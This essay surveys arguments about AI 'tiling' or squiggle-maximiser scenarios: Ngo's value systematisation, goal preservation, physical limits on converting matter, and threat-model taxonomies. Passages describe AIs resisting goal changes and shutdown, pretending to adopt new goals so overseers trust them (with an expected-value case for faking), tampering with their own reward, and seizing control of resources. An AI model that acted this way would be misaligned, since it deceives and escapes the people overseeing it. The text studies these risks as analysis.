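Ngo calls the process by which complex goals turn into simple ones value systematisation, and he models it on moral philosophy. A person starts with many values, such as honesty, dignity and kindness, and looks for a principle that explains them. A utilitarian decides that they all approximate one overriding aim, the greatest total welfare. The utilitarian then behaves much as before in everyday life, but may give very different answers in unfamiliar cases.

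Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo orders their main theories by how much each gives up for simplicity. Objective-list theories count many separate goods and have to specify them all. Preference theories replace the list with whatever people want, so a pointless wish counts as much as a sensible one, and they still have to define "preference". Hedonic theories count only pleasure.

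Some extreme hedonic utilitarians don't mind whether pleasure occurs in human minds. They talk of filling the universe with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Ngo says that once we know which small brain circuits produce pleasure best, hedonic utilitarianism will essentially be a kind of squiggle-maximising, with those circuits as the squiggles. On this comparison, an AI that tiles the universe would have adopted its goal much as these utilitarians adopted theirs, but would have chosen an object that even fewer people could accept.

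Hedonium is the clearest example of a tiling goal that people have reached through reflection, and that goal concerns the universe's whole history, not just its final state. A hedonic utilitarian counts pleasure at every moment, so a universe that contained hedonium only in its last second would score very badly.

Ngo describes sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism as strongly correlated with intelligence, and finds this somewhat worrying. Even if the correlation is real, it is weak evidence about AI, because the people concerned all have human brains and began with similar values. Those who accept the theory may also have been drawn to systematic thinking in general. Still, the comparison shows that an intelligent mind can accept such a goal after careful thought, so intelligence alone does not rule it out.

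### Do goals get simpler along with knowledge?

Ngo himself notes that compressed knowledge is slow to use, which is a problem for the first premise. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model, physicists' theory of fundamental particles, but deriving it would be extremely difficult. People and language models therefore store huge numbers of facts, and even a superintelligence would save time by doing the same. Adding a compact theory to those facts increases the total amount stored.

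Ngo responds by replacing "compressed" with "systematic". A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers the facts about the park's animals, but can now organise those facts under ideas such as kin altruism and make better guesses about an animal that has just moved in. Ngo expects greater intelligence to push minds towards this kind of hierarchy, where they could work out the details from simple principles at the top. He supports this with an analogy to well-run organisations, but admits that he can't justify it rigorously.

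The change makes the premise defensible but weakens its connection to squiggles. If the ranger can keep thousands of particular facts under one theory, an agent could keep thousands of particular values under one principle. It would become a squiggle-maximiser only if the principle overrode those values whenever they conflicted with it, as it does for a strict utilitarian.

One could also accept the premise for beliefs and deny it for goals. Reality constrains what an agent should believe much more than what it should want, so an AI with very tidy scientific beliefs might still have untidy goals. Ngo replies that beliefs and goals are hard to separate, because wanting something for its own sake is roughly like believing that it would be good. He adds that tidy goals are useful, because an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals very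 hard will also keep finding strange cases that its old categories don't cover. If it settles each case arbitrarily, its goals will become more and more complicated, and if it looks for a principle that covers them, it is already systematising its goals.

An agent does need some way to settle conflicts, but it need not be additive. The agent with the utility 2 ln a + ln b has a definite way to divide any supply of matter between its two kinds of object, and it makes both. Ngo's point about strange cases is harder to answer, because an agent with power over a whole galaxy will meet far more of them than any human has.

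### A shorter description or a simpler goal?

A commenter on Ngo's posts accepted that goals would get shorter descriptions but denied that the goals themselves would become simpler. For example, a dim AI that has to pick a number from 1 to 10 might have the goal of picking 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it becomes more intelligent and learns the concept "even", it can describe its goal in one word, but it still accepts the same five numbers. On this view, better concepts make almost everything shorter to describe, which gives an AI no reason to swap a goal about people for a goal about squiggles.

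Ngo replies that some goals don't survive a change of concepts. Someone who believes the Earth is flat may want to reach its edge. After learning that the Earth is round, they could keep that goal only by imagining an elaborate world in which physics is wrong and all the photographs from space are fake. They would more naturally adopt a new goal that is simple under the new concepts, such as going into space, reaching one of the poles or extending human exploration.

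Ngo thinks the same pressure applies, less strongly, to concepts that are merely messy. Someone who valued "air" would learn that it is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, and would have to decide whether slightly different mixtures counted, and at what pressures. They might end up valuing gases in general, and might later find that "gas" was messy too.

The commenter agreed that different old goals could turn into the same new one, but still expected the new goals to differ only slightly from the old. The discussion did not settle the point. Ngo's examples show that a goal can change in substance when an agent learns more, but they give much less support to the claim that it would change toward squiggles. None of the three replacements for reaching the edge of the Earth is additive, and one is about human exploration. An agent that always chose the nearest simple replacement could change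 its goal many times without adopting one about counting small objects.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complex goals. Dogs seem to have more complex goals than paramecia (single-celled organisms), and humans more complex goals than dogs. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compact understanding of calculus than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. A more intelligent mind may represent each thing more compactly but represent so many more things that the total still grows. The first commenter agreed and said that growing wiser had deepened his appreciation of the intricacies of what he cares about.

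The comparison between dogs and humans is suggestive, but evolution shaped their goals in different ways, so the difference in goals may not come from intelligence. Ngo's idea of systematicity also allows a mind to have more goals organised under fewer principles. For example, Tao's wish to prove a particular theorem could be one instance of a general wish to understand mathematics. Still, the evidence counts against a simple reading of the argument, that minds should want fewer things as they become more intelligent.

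### Would an agent let its goals drift?

The objection Ngo finds most compelling is to the third premise, and it relies on Bostrom's point that an agent has a reason to refuse changes to its goals. An AI that noticed its goals drifting towards squiggles would try to stop the drift, and might even accept being less intelligent to do so. Ngo thinks humans may also prevent the drift, by inspecting the AI's internal workings or changing how they train it, but he wouldn't rely on that against a superintelligence, whereas an AI's own resistance to change does not weaken as the AI becomes more capable.

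The tiling scenario assumes a fixed final goal, but Ngo's argument requires that goal to change. Both can be true only if the goal drifts before the AI can protect it, or if the AI itself causes the drift.

Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, considers an agent that wants both to keep its goals and to make them more systematic. His example is a medieval believer who wants above all to get to heaven, then becomes intelligent enough to conclude that there are no souls. Keeping the goal unchanged would mean acting on increasingly complicated suppositions about what God would want if God existed. The believer has to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while alive.

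Ngo suggests treating an agent's goals as self-interested members of a coalition, which bargain with a general drive to make the goals more systematic. Rewards and other outside pressures affect each member's bargaining strength but don't fully determine the outcome. In this picture, how an agent's goals develop depends heavily on what they were at the start. Squiggle-maximising is the limiting case in which the drive to systematise can win every negotiation.

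The allocation example shows how bargaining could change the result. Suppose one member of the coalition cares only about the number of objects of the first kind, and another only about the second. An agent that maximises 2a + b gives the second member nothing. But maximising 2 ln a + ln b is the same as maximising a² × b, a weighted version of the formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed for fair bargains. If the first member has twice the bargaining power and both get nothing without a deal, they split the matter 67 to 33. Either member alone would have tiled the universe with one kind of object, so the bargain adds some variety, but two kinds of object are still far from a varied civilisation.

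*Coalitional agency* also discusses why the bargaining might fail. Developers might change the AI's goals through training without its consent. Ngo answers that AIs may come to influence their own training, for example by producing the data or persuading people to change the training. A later, more intelligent version might also break promises an earlier version made. Ngo hopes it would keep them, since a version that ignores its predecessors gives its successors a reason to ignore it. He calls all of this speculative. This hope is the weakest part of his argument, because a later version might be confident that it could bind its successors in some other way.

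Even a perfectly kept bargain protects only the goals in the coalition at the beginning. If the agent adds up the goals' scores, and one goal is additive while the others level off, the additive goal will still receive nearly all the resources as they grow, as in the example with 2a + 20 ln b. Ngo notes in a reply to a reader that his argument doesn't require an AI to have a single goal. He is asking why some of its goals would be of the tiling kind.

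### One in four, give or take a factor of a hundred

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky answered "maybe 1:3 against", and added that he had never considered the question before that day. He thought one in four was probably off by no more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction.

A probability of one in four can't be ten times higher, so the margin makes sense only if it applies to the odds. If odds of 1 to 3 are wrong by up to a factor of ten, the true odds could be anywhere from 1 to 30 to as high as 10 to 3, which is a probability of about 3% to 77%. If they are wrong by up to a factor of a hundred, the range is about 0.3% to 97%, so the estimate rules out very little. It also covers only whether superintelligences that nobody controls would spend most of their resources on tiny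 squiggles, not how likely a catastrophe is.

Taken at face value, this estimate means that Yudkowsky, who named the squiggle maximiser, expects three out of four uncontrolled superintelligences to do something else with most of their resources. When Ngo asked whether their goals might be as complicated as a typical person's ideas about how to organise civilisation, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be shocked if they were far more complicated. Training might give an AI new preferences much faster than evolution and experience gave them to humans. Many of these might then survive when the AI reflected on them, though he thinks this second step is much less likely than the first. Alternatively, random detail might enter the AI's first attempts at reflection and stay there permanently.

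## What could prevent the conversion from being completed?

Physical limits would keep an AI from converting most of the universe, but no known limit would keep it from converting the Earth. Rivals could stop it early or force it to share resources, and it could also lose the goal behind the conversion. Any of this would help humans only if it happened early enough, because they would die when the AI converted the Earth.

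### Taking the Earth apart

To take the Earth apart, an AI has to lift the planet's material against its own gravity. For a ball of even density with mass M and radius R, this takes an energy of

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth, E is about 2.2 × 10^32 joules (the true figure is somewhat higher, because the Earth is denser towards its centre). The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so its whole output would supply this energy in about a week.

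Almost all of that output misses the Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the sunlight that the Earth intercepts at 2 × 10^17 watts and the power humanity controls at about 12 trillion watts. Supplying the energy would take about 35 million years with all of that sunlight, and about 590 billion years with the power humanity controls. An AI would therefore need to collect sunlight elsewhere first.

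*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could dismantle Mercury and turn half of its material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use a tenth of their power to launch material into space. Each batch of collectors takes five years to make and put in place, but the added power speeds up the mining. Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of it is removed in the last four.

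Waste heat would probably make dismantling a planet much slower. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling Mercury's core might be a problem. In a rough calculation for the Earth, a surface at 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium, would radiate about 2.9 × 10^19 watts. If the machinery wasted one joule as heat for every joule that went into lifting material off the planet, radiating that heat away would take about 250,000 years. The AI could shorten this by building radiators much larger than the planet, so heat would slow the work but not prevent it. The delay would not save anyone, since humans can't live on a surface at 1,000 kelvin.

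### How far the AI could spread

Sending machines to other galaxies would take much less energy than dismantling the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram self-copying machine, carried by a rocket that is needed only to slow it down on arrival. They calculate that launching two 15-tonne probes at 80% of the speed of light towards each of about 760 million galaxies would use the Sun's output for six hours, even if the collectors captured only a third of it and the launchers wasted half of that. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launch would take 11,400 years.

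These figures rely on two large assumptions. One is that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, such as an acorn growing into an oak. The other is that machines will be able to take over any task. The calculation shows that known physics allows such a launch, but not that anyone could build the equipment.

The expansion of space sets a firmer limit. Because the expansion is accelerating, even light that leaves the Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. An AI that starts on Earth can therefore never tile the whole universe, or even most of the part we can observe.

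An AI with slower probes could reach less of the universe. Probes that maintained half the speed of light could travel half as far as light and reach an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach a thousandth of the volume. A probe that coasts also loses speed as space expands, which can cut its range by up to another half.

Delaying the start by even a million years would make little difference. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, or one part in five billion of the reachable volume. By Ord's estimates, waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain. If preparing for a million years raised an AI's chance of success by 1%, it would on average gain far more galaxies than it lost by waiting.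 All these figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the limits may not hold if the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating.

Distance would also cut the AI's settlements off from each other. A probe that went more than halfway to the edge could never return or send a signal home. This would discourage an AI that wanted a single connected civilisation, but not one with an additive goal, because a paperclip in a distant galaxy counts as much as one on Earth, even if nobody at home ever learns that it exists.

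### Unsuitable matter

Most of what the AI could reach would be hard to make into anything. The physicists and philosophers Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated how much matter of each kind probes could reach at 99% of the speed of light. The estimates work out to these shares of the total mass:

| Kind of matter | Share of reachable mass |
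|---|---|
| Dark matter | 85% |
| Gas between galaxies | 14% |
| Stars, including dead ones | 0.8% |
| Gas between stars | 0.3% |
| Black holes | 0.02% |
| Planets and other condensed matter | 0.001% |

Dark matter is known only through its gravity, and nobody knows how to build anything from it. If it can't be made into paperclips, an AI could convert at most about 15% of the mass within its reach. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that dark matter might still serve as fuel.

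Most ordinary matter is hydrogen and helium, because the early universe produced almost nothing else and stars have since turned only a small part of it into heavier elements. The paper puts carbon at 0.46% of the mass in gas clouds and stars. Even if all ordinary matter contained that much, carbon would make up only about 0.07% of everything within reach. A paperclip needs iron, and a molecular squiggle probably needs carbon or something similar, because helium forms almost no compounds.

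An AI could make heavier elements by nuclear fusion, which releases energy for elements up to about iron. Stars will make some of these elements anyway, but after a trillion years about 80% of ordinary matter would still be hydrogen and helium. The AI would have to gather and fuse most of its raw material itself, which would take a lot of time and equipment but would also supply energy.

### Where the disorder goes

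An AI that arranges scattered atoms into a pattern has to create disorder somewhere else. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall state. Atoms drifting through space could be almost anywhere, while the atoms of a paperclip have to be in particular places, so turning gas into paperclips lowers the gas's entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so something else must gain at least as much entropy as the gas loses, usually by absorbing heat.

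Landauer's limit gives the smallest possible cost of removing disorder in this way. Each bit requires at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever takes up the heat. The coldest thing available almost everywhere is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is at about 3 kelvin.

Assume, roughly, that there is one atom per cubic metre between galaxies and 10^29 per cubic metre in solid iron. Halving the space an atom can be in removes one bit of entropy, and getting from the first density to the second takes about 96 halvings. At 3 kelvin, this takes at least 2.8 × 10^−21 joules per atom. Turning one atom of hydrogen into helium releases about 10^−12 joules, enough to meet that minimum for nearly 400 million atoms. Real machinery would use far more than the minimum, but even very inefficient machinery could have enough energy.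 The entropy would still have to go somewhere, so some of the reachable energy would end up as waste heat rather than paperclips.

The AI also has to convert its own machinery last, because it needs factories, probes and computers to do the work. Suppose a set of machines can convert a thousand times its own mass before it wears out. The AI could then use a thousandth of its equipment to convert the rest, and a thousandth of that remainder to convert the rest of it. After three rounds, only a billionth of the original equipment would be left. But unless the AI could build working machines out of paperclips, some equipment would always be left over in each galaxy.

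An agent that values only the final state could convert its remaining machinery just before its time horizon ends. But an agent that values every moment would want to keep some machinery for repairs and defence throughout the period over which it adds up value, so it might never literally complete the conversion.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's limit is lower at lower temperatures, and the background radiation cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will reach a minimum temperature of about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. One joule would then power about 10^30 times as many irreversible computing steps as it does today. By their estimate, the mass of the Earth could power more computation then than the observable universe could now.

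Under the "aestivation hypothesis", named after the way some animals sleep through the summer, we see no aliens because early civilisations spread out, secured their resources and went quiet until the universe gets colder. They would not postpone for ever, because waiting stops helping once the universe reaches its lowest temperature.

If the same reasoning held for tiling, an AI might leave most of its matter unconverted for over a trillion years. An agent that values only the final state would lose nothing by waiting if its time horizon came after the delay. Even an agent that values every moment might accept the delay, since the protons in ordinary atoms should last at least 10^34 years.

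In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that waiting for the universe to cool would gain nothing in a universe like ours. The hypothesis assumes that a computer has to put its waste entropy into the background radiation. But the universe contains many bodies at different temperatures, and an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can move entropy into the cold one. This uses up one bit of existing order for each bit of disorder it removes, whatever the temperature of the background.

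Waiting would therefore help only after a civilisation had taken control of all accessible matter and let all of it reach the same temperature. Suppose that by then its matter is at 100 kelvin, while the background is at 10 kelvin and will later fall to 1 kelvin. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

where T_R is the temperature of the matter and T that of the background. Using the difference at once gives 6.7 units, and waiting gives 94.4. Even in that situation, a civilisation that could still find more matter could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a new store, so it would not have to wait.

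They add that the same argument applies to a civilisation that wants to move matter into particular configurations, with friction taking the place of computing errors. The argument therefore covers an AI that tiles the universe. They also admit that their model leaves out much of real cosmology, so it is unclear whether waiting would be worthwhile even at the very end.

The reply looks convincing about the present universe, but the dispute is less important to humans than it may seem. In both accounts the civilisation first takes control of matter, and the accounts differ only on when it uses that matter. Bennett and colleagues think the falling temperature gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize as much of the universe as it can, including matter that is useless today.

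### Rivals

Other powerful agents could stop an AI completely, especially early on, when people might still be able to switch it off or destroy it. Later, rival agents might force it to share resources with them.

Suppose a paperclip AI and an equally strong stamp AI could fight over a galaxy. War would destroy a fifth of the galaxy's resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would then expect 40% of the galaxy from a war, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%. If one side had only a 1% chance of winning, it would expect 0.8% from a war and its opponent would expect 79.2%. Both would then gain from any deal that gave the weaker side between 0.8% and 20.8%.

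Humans could do well out of such a deal. Even 0.8% of the affectable universe would be about 160 million galaxies. But humans would need a real chance of winning, or a way to make the AI lose a lot even if it won, and the deal would have to last. If the AI expected to become much stronger, it could agree to a division now and break the agreement later.

A bargain that leaves humans out would not help them. If the paperclip AI and the stamp AI divided the Earth between them, they would still convert all of it, part into paperclips and the rest into stamps.

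Humans also can't count on aliens to stop the conversion. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in over 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. We see no sign of any of them. One possible explanation is the aestivation hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations are lying dormant until the universe cools. If that hypothesis fails, it is less likely that hidden civilisations are nearby, and an AI from Earth may have no strong rivals for a very long distance. If it did meet one, the outcome would depend partly on whether a civilisation can defend its territory against an equal. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it can.

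Some researchers hope to build bargaining into the system. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, compare many AI catastrophes to pollution and overfishing, where someone gains from an action that harms others. They propose mechanisms that charge each agent for the harm it causes. In one well-known mechanism, every agent reports how much it values each option, and the option with the highest total is chosen. Each agent then pays the difference between what the others would have got without it and what they actually get, so no agent gains by misreporting how much it values an option.

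The mechanism would not necessarily protect the Earth. Suppose humans value keeping the planet at 1,000. If an AI values converting it at 100, the mechanism preserves the planet. But if the AI values converting it at a million, the mechanism allows the conversion and charges the AI 1,000, a payment of little use to humans because they would be dead. An AI that values every paperclip equally could easily value the conversion more than humans value the planet. Someone would also have to make the AI pay, so the mechanism works best while no single agent is strong enough to ignore the rules.

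### Why an agent would keep its goal

The scenario also fails if the AI stops wanting paperclips. Bostrom's argument against this is that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. That gives the agent a reason not to change its goal deliberately, provided that it understands what it is doing, its present goal still makes sense to it, and nobody would reward it for having a different one. The argument doesn't rule out changes the agent doesn't choose, or deliberate ones when these conditions aren't met.

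### Goals that stop making sense

An AI may define its goal in concepts that later turn out to be wrong. AI safety researchers call this an ontological crisis. Suppose an AI learns to count paperclips while it believes that matter is continuous, and then discovers atoms. Its old rule doesn't determine whether a paperclip is a certain arrangement of iron atoms or anything that holds paper together. Both definitions fit every paperclip it has seen so far, but pursuing one may produce a very different universe from pursuing the other.

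The argument for keeping one's goal is little help here. If the old goal no longer applies to the world as the agent now understands it, the agent can't use that goal to choose between the readings. It needs another rule for translating old values into new concepts, and its designers may not have supplied one.

If an AI's goal is about counting objects, a discovery that changes its picture of the world seems most likely to change which object it tiles the universe with. The discovery would stop the conversion only if nothing in the new picture counted toward the goal, or if more resources could no longer raise the score. Ngo's medieval believer might end up in that position after concluding that there were no souls.

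### Changing goals to win trust

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that changes its goal on purpose. The AI wants only paperclips, has just reached human-level intelligence, and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. The change serves its original goal because it expects this to lead to more paperclips than being switched off would.

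They list three conditions for such a change. The AI must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The last condition is hard to meet because the AI could do even better by pretending to change. Suppose converting everything is worth 100 points, and an AI that openly keeps its goal has a 10% chance of surviving to do it, for an expected 10 points. An AI that really changes has a 90% chance of surviving but devotes half of its resources to paperclips, for an expected 45 points. One that only pretends gets 100 points if nobody notices, so it prefers to pretend whenever its chance of going unnoticed is above 45%. Even a real change might not last, since the AI could hide a program that later restores its old goal.

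A change can also go badly for the original goal. In another example, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI form an alliance and adopt a utility function that weights the two objects equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their mixed utility function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip AI accepted each change willingly, but it now wants to eliminate paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have added a rule against any later change that its original goal would reject. They also note that allies would trust the AI less if its old goal had made the new one easier to change.

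Equal weights might not be enough to preserve the first alliance. If both AIs maximized the total number of paperclips and thumbtacks, they would make only whichever took fewer resources. To keep both AIs in the alliance, they would need to agree on a division of resources, or on a utility function that rewards having some of each.

How much an AI changes its goal depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to keep its goal if it is by far the strongest agent around, and to change it somewhat if it has a few strong rivals. At the other extreme, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, cannot coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each would then give up almost all of its original goal in favour of whatever helps it influence the others and survive.

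In that last case, the AI would stop tiling space with paperclips, but this should not reassure humans much, because the same pressure would also remove any concern it had for them. The classic scenario belongs to the first case, where the argument gives the AI no reason to change. The argument could still help earlier, while people are strong enough to demand that the AI change and can check that it really has.

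### Rewriting the goal so that nothing is left to do

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) argues that any designed superintelligence would end up inert. In its example, a program solves a puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid. The program scores 100 for putting the tiles in order, minus one for every step. The shortest solution has two steps, so the best possible score is 98. If the program can also rewrite its scoring rule, it can switch to one that always gives an infinite score, and it then has no reason to move another tile.

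Menezes thinks human designers can't prevent a superintelligence from rewriting its own utility function, because it would by definition find a way around their protections. He makes an exception for systems that evolve, because the ones that become inert die out, leaving those that try to persist. A designed superintelligence might also start such an evolving system before it rewrites its utility function. This becomes more likely the harder the rewriting is, so Menezes concludes that better protection of the utility function makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous.

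The argument shows that such a system could rewrite its goal, but not that it would have a reason to. Under the original rule, rewriting the goal scores −1, because it takes a step and leaves the tiles out of order, while solving the puzzle scores 98. The plan gets the infinite score only if the program evaluates it under the new rule, which the program has not yet adopted. Miller and colleagues make the same reply about an AI that tampers with the part of its memory that measures its progress. They say that if an AI did that, we were wrong about its goal, and its goal had been a high number in its memory all along.

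An AI that replaced its utility function with a constant would be indifferent to everything and might well do nothing. But one that wanted its memory to hold a high number for as long as possible would have to protect that memory, and doing so indefinitely can take a lot of resources. Even an AI that was certain to become inert eventually could do enormous damage first.

### Successors and distant copies

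An AI that tries to preserve its goal might decide not to improve itself, because a more intelligent successor with a different goal may take the resources for its own use. The AI would then face the same problem with its successor that humans faced with the AI.

Whether an AI should risk building a successor that might not keep its goal depends on how much it could gain. Suppose the successor would make m times as many paperclips as the AI itself if it kept the goal, and none if it didn't. If the probability that it keeps the goal is q, building it increases the expected number of paperclips when q × m is greater than 1. A weak AI that could become a thousand times more productive should go ahead even if the chance of success is only 0.2%. An AI that already controls most of the matter it can reach, and would gain only 1%, should refuse unless it is more than 99% sure.

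Fear of successors would therefore restrain an AI mainly after it had become powerful. A secure AI could also spend a long time checking the design, since by Ord's estimates a million-year delay would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies beyond its reach. An AI that expected people to switch it off next month would not have that time and would have more reason to gamble.

The AI would face a similar risk with the copies it sent to other galaxies. Ord points out that if a civilisation spread over such distances, its settlements' values might drift apart over billions of years. Error-correcting codes can prevent drift caused by copying errors, keeping stored data as accurate as the AI wants while using little energy. But the copies would go on learning, and two of them might solve the same ontological crisis in different ways. One might then fill its galaxy with steel paperclips,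 while the other filled its own with something the original AI would not have counted as paperclips. Once the galaxies were isolated, neither copy could affect the other.

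## Is tiling a separate threat from other kinds of AI catastrophe?

Tiling describes how a catastrophe ends more than how it starts. An AI that wanted paperclips would take over in much the same way as an AI with almost any other open-ended goal, so tiling is hardly a separate threat for anyone trying to prevent the takeover. The AI's goal could still matter afterward, because it could affect whether the AI leaves anything for humans. Researchers disagree about how many misaligned AIs would.

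### Cause, path and outcome

A threat model describes how a harm could happen. It can have three parts: a cause (what goes wrong when people build or use AI), a path (what happens between the cause and the harm) and an outcome (the state the world ends up in).

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah combines a development model, which explains how people build a powerful AI, with a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. Published schemes often leave out one of the two. For the "utility maximizer" threat, Shah puts two question marks in place of the development model. The tiling scenario has the same gap, because it describes what a paperclip maker does but not how anyone would build one. Ngo's argument from simplicity is one attempt to fill that gap.

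*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* reports that researchers at DeepMind classified threat models by the technical cause of the misalignment and the path to catastrophe. This classification doesn't depend on what the AI finally makes, so a paperclip maker and a stamp maker with the same cause and path would belong to the same class. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) starts from the outcome instead. It covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, which includes tiling but excludes a loss of control that leaves most people alive.

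The table compares tiling with three other threats on all three parts.

| Threat | Cause | Path | Outcome | What is left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling | The AI has an additive goal, and the object that scores best is worthless to humans | It gathers resources and removes obstacles | Copies of one configuration everywhere within reach | Nothing |
| An AI that seizes its reward | The AI values the signal that its makers use to reward it | It takes control of the signal, then protects it | A signal at its maximum, surrounded by defences | Little or nothing, unless the defences are cheap |
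| An AI with many mixed goals | Training produces many goals that its makers didn't intend | It gathers resources and removes obstacles | A varied universe arranged to suit the AI | Depends on whether any of the goals favours humans |
| Gradual loss of control | People and organisations hand over more and more decisions | There is no takeover, but people slowly lose the ability to change course | A world that nobody can steer | Possibly a good deal for a long time, possibly nothing in the end |

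A reward-seizing AI could also become a tiler, depending on exactly what it values. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that an AI whose only goal is a high number in its memory might aim to survive for a very long time, or to run many copies of itself at high speed, and might transform the Earth to do so. If its goal is to keep one number high, it builds defences around one machine. If it adds up the reward of all its copies, it does best by filling space with the smallest device that can register a reward.

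Gradual loss of control differs more from tiling because it needs no single agent with a final goal, so there may be no utility function to score and no target configuration. Kovarik and colleagues use a scheme by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe that divides AI risk into misuse, accidents and systemic risk. In this scheme, the tiler, the reward-seizer and the AI with mixed goals all count as accidents, while gradual loss of control is a systemic risk.

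### The case for a separate category

Tiling can happen without anyone intending harm, which distinguishes it from misuse but not from the other three threats. The wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer* presents it as the standard example of how an AI could destroy humanity even if competent people built it and meant no harm.

Another reason to treat tiling as a separate threat is that the outcome is total and permanent. If a pandemic killed every human, other animals would survive and intelligent life might evolve again. A tiler would use up the material that new life needs. DataPacRat (2013), in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, asked LessWrong readers to choose between a universe in which only a paperclip AI survives and one in which the AI dies too. Some preferred the second because a surviving AI would prevent life from arising again. Permanence distinguishes tiling from most natural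 disasters, but any AI that expands and guards its territory would have the same effect.

Supporters can also say that a tiler leaves nothing of value. Most people would probably agree, but some readers of that thread did not. One thought the paperclip AI's existence would be better than nothing, though far from the best use of the resources. It could satisfy its desires, make scientific discoveries and perhaps feel pleasure. Each of these is good according to some theory of welfare. Another replied that the AI might want paperclips in places it could never reach. If frustrated desires count against a life, its existence could be worse than nothing.

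How long the AI's mind exists depends partly on when its goal is scored, because an agent that values only the final state could wait until just before the end to convert its own computers. The value of the outcome also depends on what fills the universe. Some hedonic utilitarians would call a universe tiled with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, the best possible outcome.

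### Sixteen goals instead of one

The argument against treating tiling as a separate threat is that most misaligned goals lead to catastrophe in the same way. An AI with sixteen goals can use up the Earth as surely as an AI with one, since it can put extra steel and energy toward any of the sixteen.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that if training gives an AI a messy utility function "with a hundred pieces", at least one piece will probably cover so much of the world that the AI can always do slightly better by using a little more energy. One such piece is enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's output. He thinks these open-ended pieces are likely because a goal needs extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort.

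Suppose each of an AI's goals has a 10% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others, and one open-ended goal is enough to make the AI want everything. The chance that it wants everything is then 10% with one goal, 81% with sixteen, and above 99.99% with a hundred. On these assumptions, having more goals makes an AI more dangerous.

But the same arithmetic applies to goals that favour humans. If each goal has a 1% chance of including some concern for people's survival, the chance that at least one does is 1% for a single goal, 15% for sixteen and 63% for a hundred. These figures are illustrative and assume that the chances are independent, which they would not be, because one training process shapes all the goals. A goal that concerns humans could also be hostile to them. Still, an AI with many goals is more likely to have some reason to spare people, even though it is also more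 likely to have a goal that would use all available resources.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Such a reason could be very weak and still save people, because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's light. The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth blocks a disc of radius R at a distance d. Its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10^−10, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose only that share of its energy. Keeping human bodies running would take even less. Yudkowsky estimates 100 watts a person, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

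The AI might take the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, which makes it the best nearby source of material for computers. Without the Sun, the AI would have to light the Earth itself, which would take about 5.5 × 10^34 joules over ten billion years. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, so the AI would need only about one part in 23 billion of the Sun's mass.

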